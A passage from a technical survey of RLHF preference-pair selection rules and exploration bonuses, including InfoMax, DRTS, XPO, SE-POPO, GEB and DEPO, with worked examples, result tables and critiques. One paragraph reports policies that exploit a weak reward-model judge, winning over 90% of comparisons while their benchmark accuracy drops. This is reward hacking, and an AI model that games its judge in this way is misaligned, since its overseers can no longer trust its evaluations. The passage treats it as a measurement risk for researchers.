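| A, C | 55.0% | 76.9% | 90.0% | 35.0 |
| A, D | 89.1% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 5.7 |
| B, C | 42.6% | 73.1% | 90.9% | 48.3 |
| B, D | 83.2% | 90.9% | 95.3% | 12.1 |
| C, D | 52.5% | 78.6% | 92.4% | 39.9 |

The rules below follow the versions tested in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). *Random choice* selects each pair with probability 1/6, without using the table.

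*InfoMax* picks the pair whose preference is most uncertain, measured as the highest plausible preference probability minus the lowest. Here that pair is B and C. The rule comes from Saha (2021), but the original first discards every response that can no longer be the best, according to *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026). C's highest plausible score is 0.7 and A's lowest is 0.9, so the original rule would discard C. It would also discard D, and therefore compare A with B.

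*Double Thompson sampling*, which Wu and Liu introduced in 2016, draws a random score for each response within its bounds and picks the response with the highest draw. It then redraws until a different response has the highest draw, and picks that one second. A's draws lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and B's between 0.4 and 1.2, while C's and D's never reach 0.9. The first pick is therefore A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. Either way, the pair is A and B, unless the software stops redrawing and picks the second response at random.

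Pásztor and colleagues proposed *MaxMinLCB* in 2024. For each response, it finds the opponent against which the response's lowest plausible chance of winning is smallest. That chance is 42.6% for A (against B), 33.2% for B (against A), 9.1% for C and 4.7% for D (both against B). A has the best worst case, so the rule pairs A with that opponent, B.

The last two rules favor pairs with a large difference in quality. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the highest plausible probability in the table. B and D have the highest, at 95.3%, just ahead of A and D at 94.8%, because B's wider margin lets its score reach 1.2. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) pairs the response with the highest score in one set of random draws with the response that has the lowest score in a second set. D always has the lowest draw here, so the rule compares A with D 75% of the time and B with D 25%. Melikidze and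 colleagues designed both rules around a 2025 hypothesis by Geng and colleagues that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than the quality of either one.

### What the regret bounds promise

Saha's original rule has regret of at most order $d\sqrt{T}/\kappa$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over all pairs the learner might show. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that scores are a weighted sum of known features, and that the gaps between scores stay within a known limit.

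Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also have proofs that average regret falls to zero, though under different conditions. Wu and Liu measure double Thompson sampling's regret against the *Copeland winner*, the option that beats the largest number of others. Their guarantee doesn't require hidden scores, and a Copeland winner always exists, even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues replaced the original uncertainty estimates with the disagreement within a small neural ensemble, so these proofs don't apply to their experiments.

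Near-certain comparisons can make the factor $1/\kappa$ very large. The algorithm by Zhang, Li and colleagues confines this factor to a slow-growing term. It first picks the response with the highest estimated score, which is A in the example. It then gives each possible opponent a total equal to its estimated score plus twice the amount by which its gap to A could be overestimated. For B, the gap could be −0.3 instead of 0.2, so the total is $0.8+2\times0.5=1.8$. For C, the gap could be 0.2 instead of 1.2, so the total is $-0.2+2\times1.0=1.8$. D's total is −0.7. B and C tie for the highest total, so the algorithm could choose either as A's opponent.

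The proof relies on counting the regret of both responses. If both are nearly as good as the best response, the gap between them must be small, so the judge is about equally likely to choose either one, and the choice gives a lot of information about the scores. If only the first response has to be good, the second can be so poor that the judge's choice is predictable and gives little information.

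For linear scores between $-B$ and $B$, the resulting bound is of the order of

$$d\sqrt{BT}+\frac{d^2B^2}{[\sigma'(2B)]^2},$$

where $\sigma'(2B)$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest possible gap. The growth of the first term with $d$ and $T$ matches a known lower limit for any algorithm. The second term contains the square of the old factor. With ten features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller than the old one after about 11,000 rounds if gaps stay below 2. If gaps can reach 10, this takes about 30 trillion rounds. The algorithm is also expensive to run, because in every round it has to search all the reward functions that still fit the data, and the proof assumes that it does this exactly.

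### Limits on how bad the exploration may be

Early in learning, almost any response might still be the best, so Saha's rule can show a user two poor ones. Deb and colleagues add a constraint for services that already have an acceptable system, the *baseline*. They rate a response by $s$, its probability of beating the best available response, which can be at most 50%. After every round $t$, the learner must satisfy

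$$\sum_{i\le t}\max\{s_i(y_1),s_i(y_2)\}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i\le t}s_i(\text{baseline}).$$

If the four estimated scores above are the true ones and the baseline always answers with B, the values of $s$ are 50% for A, 45% for B, 23% for C and 8% for D. With $\alpha=0.1$, the better response in each pair must average at least 40.5% across rounds. Showing C and D falls short of this by 17 percentage points, while showing A and B exceeds it by 9.5, so two rounds with A and B make up for one with C and D.

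These values are unknown, so the learner keeps a running total of the surplus that its confidence bounds guarantee. If the most informative pair could push this total below zero, the learner instead shows the baseline's response with a promising response whose gap to the baseline is as uncertain as possible. This comparison is at least half as uncertain as the rejected pair. Comparing the baseline's response with itself would also be safe but would provide no information.

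For linear scores, this caution adds an amount to the regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The amount is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the tolerance quadruples it. In simulations with 50 options, ten features and $\alpha=0.05$, the cumulative total for Saha's rule dropped to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The constrained version never fell below 99% but had 39% more regret than Saha's rule. Always showing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the constrained version. However, the safety proof doesn't cover these runs, because Deb and colleagues cut the two learners' confidence margins to 2% and 5% of their theoretical size.

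When scores aren't linear, the learner uses *inverse gap weighting*, which needs no margin of error for each response. Each response other than the leader is picked with probability $1/(K+\gamma\cdot\text{gap})$, where $K$ is the number of responses, $\gamma$ is a setting that rises over time, and the gap is the response's estimated distance from the leader. The leader gets the remaining probability. With $\gamma=10$, the four responses have probabilities of 74%, 17%, 6% and 3%. The learner draws both responses this way and can draw the same one twice. In simulations, a constrained version stayed within the limit but had 2.7 times the regret of the unconstrained one.

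The constraint protects users less than it might seem to, because it applies only to the better response in each pair. A learner could show A with D in every round without violating it. The method also requires the probability that the baseline beats the best response, or at least bounds on that probability, and a developer may not know either before launching the new system.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

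Melikidze and colleagues tested the selection rules by using them to build a training set. They took about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had 30 open-weight language models answer each one. The models came from 12 families and ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. In each round, a reward model with twenty small heads scored the responses to 64 prompts, the selection rule picked one pair of responses per prompt, and they updated the reward model with the results.

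The 235-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3 judged the pairs. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. Each rating was an average of the five digits, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigned to them, so 60% on 5, 30% on 4 and 10% on 3 gave a rating of 4.5. The response with the higher average rating won. The judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time on a set of human judgements from the AlpacaEval benchmark. It was also one of the 30 models whose responses it rated.

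The researchers compared the five uncertainty-based rules with random choice and three other heuristics. *MaxMin* has the judge rate all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The *UltraFeedback* rule has the judge rate four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. *DeltaQwen* uses no judge and always treats the answer of a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters as better than that of one with 0.6 billion.

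They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on each dataset and tested it on mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and open-ended answers judged by a language model (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a standard reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, and the average difference between the judge's ratings of the chosen and rejected responses.

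| Rule | Rating gap | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of the four | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
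| Double Thompson sampling | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

After DPO, the four datasets with the largest rating gaps produced the best models, and the three rules from the bandit literature did worse than random choice. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice in mean score comes from AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also led on the other three benchmarks. The order was similar on three other prompt collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts each, where random choice gained 3.3 to 5.2 points on average and the two gap-seeking rules gained 8.8 to 11.4.

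DeltaQwen had the highest mean after DPO, although no person or model had judged any of its pairs. Much of the improvement on these benchmarks can therefore come from training a model to write more like a strong model and less like a weak one, without any other information about preferences. This makes the benchmarks a poor test of whether a selection rule helps a learner find out what people want. DeltaQwen came last by a wide margin on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can tell good answers from bad ones on many kinds of task.

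The gap-seeking rules' advantage on RewardBench 2 is less certain than the table suggests. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the mean gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random choice. They had tuned the selection rules' settings separately for DPO and for reward models, using the same benchmarks. This tuning could explain part of the difference from the table. The repeated runs gave stronger support for the advantage after DPO, with mean gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

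The paper's main claim, equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data, rests on models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two gap-seeking rules. These models did better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by the three bandit rules. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

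The claimed saving is only in the number of judged pairs. Choosing from 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts requires generating 300,000 responses, while random pairs for 60,000 prompts require only 120,000. Using only the five largest and five smallest models would reduce the 300,000 to 100,000, and in a test on the full set of prompts this kept most of the benefit (9.0 points compared with 11.2 for all 30 models). The selection rules also benefited from earlier preference data, because their uncertainty estimates used the features of a Skywork reward model already trained on millions of preference pairs. If expert judgements are the main expense, the saving could still be large.

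### Why low-regret pairs can be weak training data

A learner that minimizes regret is meant to pick two responses that are both close to the best. MaxMinLCB did this in ActiveUltraFeedback, where its rejected responses had an average rating of 4.68 out of 5, higher than that of the chosen responses when pairs were picked at random. Training on these pairs with DPO then meant raising the probability of one excellent response and lowering that of another.

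At the first DPO step, the policy still equals the reference model, so every comparison pushes the policy with the same strength towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If judges prefer the first response with probability $p$, the pushes in the two directions partly cancel, and the average push is proportional to $p-0.5$. This difference is 0.05 for A and B ($p=55\%$) and 0.41 for B and D ($p=91\%$), so the average push is about eight times as strong for B and D.

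This is consistent with the earlier result that near-certain comparisons carry little information, because that result concerns the size of the score gap. By the measure $p(1-p)$, a judgement on A and B gives the learner three times as much information about the size of the gap as one on B and D. DPO can learn to avoid answers like D without a precise estimate of the gap, but a reward model that has to rank good answers precisely needs comparisons between them.

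Low regret also didn't matter in ActiveUltraFeedback, because no user depended on the responses the learner showed. InfoMax did poorly for a different reason. It tended to choose small, older models because their erratic answers made their scores uncertain, so both responses in a pair were often mediocre, with little difference in quality between them.

How much a gap-seeking rule can achieve depends on how much the available responses differ in quality. When DRTS could choose only among the 15 largest models, the mean gain dropped from 11.2 points to 1.7. The 15 smallest models gave worse answers on average, but the gain was 7.3 points because they differed more in quality. In online training, all the candidates usually come from one policy, so the gaps between them are likely to be smaller than in a pool of 30 models.

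Double Thompson sampling can be the right choice when the reward model has to pick the best of many responses from a single language model, because comparisons between strong candidates are useful for that goal. Dwaracherla and colleagues had this goal in the 2024 experiment described earlier. They used a version of the method, and selection based on uncertainty greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model recognizes bad answers, and a learner that compares only strong ones gets few examples of those.

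### Selection by the policy itself

DPO has no separate reward model, so a selection rule for it can take its estimates from the policy. Muldrew and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2024. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-step rule based on it. The learner generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy gives its own responses a low probability on average. For each of these prompts, it picks the pair of responses with the largest difference in the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

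Neither step of Oh and colleagues' rule measures how much the learner knows about people's preferences, although they call the rule uncertainty-based. Entropy is high when the policy could write many different things, as with a request for a poem, even if its developers know very well which poems people like. As written, the formula also isn't adjusted for length, so it favours prompts with long answers. The second step picks the pair that the policy itself ranks most decisively, which makes it closer to DeltaUCB than to InfoMax. In the first round, the policy still equals the reference model, so all the differences are zero and the step can't distinguish between pairs.

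Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, object that such rules have no theoretical basis. Their own rule asks how different a comparison is from those the learner has already selected. It computes the gradient of the implicit reward for each response, which shows how that reward would change with every weight of the policy, and picks the prompt and pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g},\qquad g=\nabla r(x,y_1)-\nabla r(x,y_2).$$

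The matrix $V$ sums $gg^\top$ over earlier selections. Suppose its value is 10 in a direction that past comparisons have covered well and 1 in another. A comparison with a $g$ of length 1 then has an uncertainty of 0.32 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so the learner picks the second. This raises $V$ there to 2, which lowers the uncertainty of an identical comparison to 0.71. The update doesn't depend on the judge's answer, so the learner can build a varied batch before anyone has judged it.

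A full gradient is as large as the language model, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a LoRA adapter, which has 1–2% as many weights, and compress it by random projection to about 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same norm, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers.

The justification for this rule is a bound on the error in the estimated score difference, adapted from the work of Verma and colleagues on neural dueling bandits. The bound applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues argue that its conclusions extend to language models. The practical rule also differs from the bound because it scales the gradients, while the bound uses their actual lengths. The paper reports better results than earlier selection methods across several language models and preference datasets.

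InfoMax's poor results with DPO may not carry over to ActiveDPO, even though both methods select unfamiliar comparisons regardless of how good the responses are. InfoMax had to choose a pair for every prompt from the responses of 30 models of very unequal quality. ActiveDPO can skip prompts that would provide little information, and all its candidates come from the policy it is training.

### Random choice as a competitor

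Oh and colleagues compared their two-step rule with random choice in online DPO, giving both the same number of labels. They used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and prompts covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three reward models of very different quality and three versions of GPT-5. The two-step rule did not consistently improve win rate over the starting model, and with some judges it did worse than random choice.

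Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the active rule, which did not reduce the number of human judgements needed in these experiments. If it had, the extra time would have mattered little, since computing time is often cheaper than people's time.

The active rule did help when training was unstable. On harmlessness prompts, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points on seven standard benchmarks after training on random pairs labelled by one of the reward models. The standard deviation was 15.9 points because some runs collapsed and others did not. With the active rule, the average change was 0.1 points and the standard deviation was 0.4. The difference was much smaller for the other models tested on these prompts. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the active rule preserved general abilities better, but random choice led to higher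 win rates.

The same experiments show why comparing selection rules by win rate alone is risky. With the weakest reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons against the starting model while their accuracy on the seven benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. In such a setting, a selection rule could seem better only because it helps the policy exploit the judge's errors faster.

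Oh and colleagues suggest that a selection rule adds little because a well-trained model's responses are already varied enough. The results with the 15 largest models in ActiveUltraFeedback fit this explanation, but those of Dwaracherla and colleagues show that it can't always hold. The study by Oh and colleagues is also narrower than its title suggests. They tested only one active rule, which doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty, so their results provide little evidence about rules that do.

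ActiveUltraFeedback contains further evidence in favour of random choice. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the training with SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts the reward for the length of the response. Random pairs then gave a mean gain of 16.6 points, compared with 18.1 for DRTS and 17.5 for DeltaUCB. The standard deviation between training runs was about 1.5 points, so these differences may be due to chance. Changing the training method also helped more than changing the selection rule, since random pairs with SimPO beat every rule with DPO. With IPO, another variant, random choice gained 12.3 points, DeltaUCB 12.6 and DRTS 15.8. The gap-seeking rules reached their best results with far fewer pairs, while random choice needed most of the dataset to catch up. They are therefore most useful when the budget for judgements is small and the candidates differ widely in quality, although this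 was not tested with human judges.

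## Using uncertainty when the language model is trained

Suppose a reward model gives response A a reward of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and response B a reward of 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If the developer adds the uncertainty to the reward as an *exploration bonus*, A gets 3.5 and B gets 1.4, so training favours A. If the developer subtracts it as an *uncertainty penalty*, A gets 0.5 and B gets 1.0, so training favours B.

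Adding the uncertainty to the reward estimate makes sense while the learner is still gathering data. Trying A takes only one comparison. If A is poor, the judge's choice lowers its estimate, and if A is good, the learner has found a response better than B. The selection rules of the previous section can't ensure on their own that A is tried, because they choose among responses the policy has already written and can rarely select A if the policy almost never writes it.

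If the estimates are unbiased, A's expected reward is still 2.0, so A is no worse than B on average. Subtracting still makes sense for the policy that the developer releases, because training searches a huge number of responses for those with the highest estimated reward and so tends to find ones that the reward model overrates. Among 16 equally good responses whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.8 points too high.

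### How optimism becomes a term in the loss

A direct bonus requires an uncertainty estimate for every response the policy might write. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method called XPO, which adds one term to the DPO loss. XPO relies on an old principle from bandit theory, which is to consider all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well and act on the one that predicts the highest reward.

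Write $V(r)$ for the best value of the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, that any policy can reach under the reward function $r$. An optimistic learner maximizes

$$\text{log-likelihood}(r)+\alpha\big(V(r)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The subtracted average is necessary because comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. Without it, the learner could raise $V$ by adding ten points to every response.

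The DPO identity turns this into a statement about the policy. If $\pi$ is the best policy for $r$, then $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+V(r)$. Averaging both sides over responses from the reference model and rearranging gives

$$V(r)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

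Only $\log\pi$ depends on the policy, so the XPO loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{XPO}}(\pi)=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

with $\tilde y_i$ drawn from the reference model and the factor $\beta$ absorbed into $\alpha$. Xie and colleagues derive the same term for token-by-token generation.

Minimizing the new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model tends to write, which leaves more probability for other responses. If the reference gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, moving the policy to 50% each lowers the average of $\log\pi$ from −0.33 to −0.69. The loss contains no explicit measure of uncertainty, which affects training only through the likelihood term (the DPO loss). If many comparisons show that the common response is better, moving away from it raises the DPO loss by more than it lowers the new term. If there are no comparisons,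 the move leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

The argument for such a term comes from a proof about online DPO without it. If there are two possible responses and the reference model rarely writes the better one, then with constant probability every policy in the first $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is clearly below the optimum. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. XPO avoids this dependence on $\beta$, but its error bound contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards.

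In the experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went through three rounds of training on comparisons from a preference model. XPO finished with a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, XPO scored 27.2, compared with 24.9 without the bonus. After the first round, XPO had been slightly behind on both. Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can shift these win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than the gains. An earlier model trained on the best and worst of eight responses scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. That method is simple but needs four times as many generated responses.

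### When the opponent is too weak

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ arises because XPO compares the current policy's response with one from the reference model. Suppose a typical reference response has a reward of 0, a good response 5 and the best response 8. Against the reference response, the good response loses about one comparison in 150 and the best one in 3,000. The learner needs hundreds of comparisons to detect a difference between the two, even though the best response would win 95% of direct comparisons with the good one. Comparing with the reference model therefore causes the loss of information in near-certain comparisons described earlier.

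*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes in a method called SE-POPO. First, the bonus is the estimated probability that the policy's response beats the opponent's, instead of the estimated reward. A probability can't exceed one, so the learner gains little by assuming enormous rewards. Second, the opponent improves during training, which runs in blocks, because the policy from one block supplies the opposing responses in the next. Even against a poor opponent, a block produces a policy better than that opponent by a fixed amount, so about $R_{\max}$ blocks are enough to reach an opponent close to the best.

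The number of comparisons in the resulting guarantee grows as $R_{\max}^7$, while XPO's bound implies growth of at least $e^{4R_{\max}}$. At $R_{\max}=5$, these factors are about 78,000 and 485 million. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features. This fits poorly with the Bradley-Terry model, in which they follow a logistic curve, but an appendix extends the result to more general models.

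The version that Chen and colleagues ran is closer to XPO than the theory suggests. The full bonus requires new responses from the policy during every update, which was too slow, so they kept only the half that concerns the opponent's responses $y'$:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

Maximizing this also lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. The main difference from XPO is that the downward force on $\log\pi$ fades once the probability is far from the reference, instead of staying constant.

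With the same kind of Llama model and three rounds, SE-POPO reached 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, XPO 38.2% and plain DPO 36.1%. The differences were smaller in the two tests that used the simulated judge from training. In the one with new prompts from the training distribution, the win rates over the starting model were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus and expect the full version to add less.

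A separate test used DPO without a bonus to isolate the effect of the choice of opponent. When both responses came from the latest policy, the win rate over the starting model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When one response came from the starting model, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. This fits the argument that the policy eventually stops learning from a fixed, weak opponent, but each setup was run only once.

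### Comparing the wrong pairs

Optimism can fail more badly when the algorithm makes a different comparison from the one optimism favours. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) found this problem in VPO (Cen et al., 2024). VPO measures optimism relative to a fixed *calibration policy* but draws both responses from the current policy.

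Their example has three responses and no prompt. Response $a_0$ has a reward of 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ have a reward of 0. The first policy picks among them at random, and the calibration policy mostly picks $a_0$. With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include $a_0$. The data then contain no information about how $a_0$ compares with the others, and the bonus favors a policy that looks much better than the calibration policy. The optimistic solution gives $a_0$ the lowest possible reward and one of the others the highest. The next policy therefore almost never produces $a_0$, so the next comparison is again between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and doesn't correct the mistake.

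The proof shows that with a probability of at least 16%, every policy after the first stays at least half a point below the optimum for $\frac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the learner considers possible. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds during this period. With $r_{\max}=1$, the period lasts 11,000 rounds at $\beta=0.1$ and $2.6\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.02$. OpenAI found that $\beta=0.02$ worked well for InstructGPT, an early model it trained with RLHF.

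Li and Yan show that drawing one response from the calibration policy, as XPO does with the reference model, also fails when the reference is poor. In their second example, the reference almost always writes a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Both rare responses win almost every comparison, so the learner can't tell them apart and gives them equal probability. When $\beta$ is small, this lowers the average reward by nearly one point.

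The proposed remedy is to use the learner's current policy as the calibration policy and measure optimism relative to it. The learner then compares a response from its current policy with one from the next. In the first example, a policy that writes only $a_1$ and $a_2$ becomes the calibration policy. The unknown response $a_0$ then gets the highest possible reward, so the next policy tries it, and the judge compares it with $a_1$ or $a_2$.

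The regret of this scheme grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, with no exponential factors. The exponent is 0.505 at $\beta=0.02$ and 0.67 at $\beta=1$, compared with 0.5 in earlier guarantees that have those factors. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the factors necessarily makes regret grow faster with $T$. Their theorem covers a short list of responses without prompts, and they did not train a language model. SE-POPO's moving opponent is a coarser version of the same idea, and its experiments are the closest to a practical test.

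### Bonuses that cancel or point the wrong way

A third criticism concerns the bonus formula itself. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that adding $V(r)$ to the log-likelihood, without subtracting anything, has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. As explained above, the learner can make the bonus arbitrarily large by adding the same amount to every score, which changes neither the likelihood nor the best policy.

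With other measures of distance from the reference model, the term has an effect, but in the wrong direction. If the developer uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, the bonus becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$. This is XPO's term with the opposite sign, and it is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so it rewards the learner for staying close to the reference model, where it started.

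The criticism applies to XPO and VPO less than it may seem to. XPO's term is what remains after the reference average has been subtracted, and VPO, in the form that Li and Yan analyse, subtracts a calibration average too. Li and colleagues agree that the versions of both methods that people actually run are optimistic. Their own contribution is a general recipe, GEB, that works for a whole family of divergences. Under the ordinary KL penalty, it is

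$$\text{bonus}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u(\pi(y\mid x))\big],$$

where $u$ is any positive function that falls as $\pi$ rises. XPO corresponds to $u=1-\log\pi$, and new options include $1/\pi$ and $2-\pi$.

GEB encourages exploration of responses that the reference model seldom writes. But a rare response doesn't necessarily have high epistemic uncertainty. The reference model also seldom writes gibberish, which we already know people dislike. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that have lost a comparison, so that it doesn't reduce the probability of preferred ones. Part of the bonus's effect is therefore to make the model even less likely to write responses that people have already rejected.

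On ordinary prompts, the gains were small. With a Llama model and the KL penalty, three GEB variants won 74.3% to 75.0% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 73.1%. XPO (72.4%) and VPO (71.6%) did worse than DPO, although XPO had beaten DPO in its own paper and in the SE-POPO experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, two GEB variants scored above DPO's 25.7% and one scored below it, at 24.9%. The share of distinct word pairs in the sampled text, a standard measure of variety, was nearly the same for DPO (0.270) and GEB (0.269 to 0.274).

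The benefit was clearest on problems the starting model rarely solved, as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. A program checked the answers, and each training pair combined a correct and an incorrect one. On three mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts averaged 56.9% after DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% with GEB. This measure favours a policy that varies its answers. Because a program judged the answers instead of people, the result is stronger evidence that the bonus helps find rare successes than that it helps learn what people like.

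### A bonus built from past comparisons

None of these bonuses accounts for which responses judges have already compared. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEPO, a method that does so with the bonus $b_t=\gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}$, which has the same form as ActiveDPO's selection rule. Here $\psi$ is the difference between two lists of 512 numbers that a frozen language model computes for the two responses, $V_t$ again sums over past comparisons, and $\gamma_t$ sets the scale. In theory, the learner adds $b_t$ to the estimated reward gap before converting it to a probability. This raises an unfamiliar response's estimated chance of beating its opponent.

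The table shows the results after three rounds, with eight-billion-parameter Llama models and a simulated judge. POPO combines SE-POPO's bonus with the sampling scheme that Zhang and colleagues used for every method. The first two columns are win rates against the starting model, as measured by the training judge.

| Method | Prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
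|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.5 | 36.1 ± 0.6 |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 0.4 | 38.2 ± 0.7 |
| POPO | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

DEPO leads in every column, but its lead over POPO is about as large as the stated margins. A second test used programming problems, where the winning program was decided by running the code. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones. XPO, the next best, solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%.

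Uncertainty may not have caused these gains. To save time, Zhang and colleagues also dropped the half of the bonus that needs new responses. The remaining half is $\sigma(\beta\log(\pi(y')/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'))+b_t)$ for responses $y'$ that the opponent has already written. Because $b_t$ comes from a frozen network, it doesn't depend on the policy and only changes how much weight each response gets. They scale $b_t$ to be about 0.02 for the median comparison. When the policy and the reference agree on $y'$, adding 0.02 changes that weight by 0.01%. As printed, the formula also raises the probability of $y'$, whereas SE-POPO's lowers it, so a minus sign may be missing.

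The theory doesn't establish an advantage either. The new regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ measures how much the pairs vary in the least varied direction. The older bound is proportional to $d\sqrt T$. Because the proof requires feature vectors of length at most one, their variation over all $d$ directions adds up to at most one, so $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The new bound therefore equals the older one when $\gamma = 1/d$ and is worse when $\gamma$ is smaller. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards, a dependence SE-POPO was designed to remove.

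Zhang and colleagues' measurement of how widely the comparisons cover the 512 directions has a similar problem. They report that for DEPO the ten strongest directions hold 59% of the variation and that the effective number of directions is 81% of the total. These figures can't both be right, because by their definition the first limits the effective number to 29, or 6% of 512. Counting past comparisons is still a sensible way to define a bonus, but this experiment doesn't show that it works better than the simpler terms.

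### Training without a bonus

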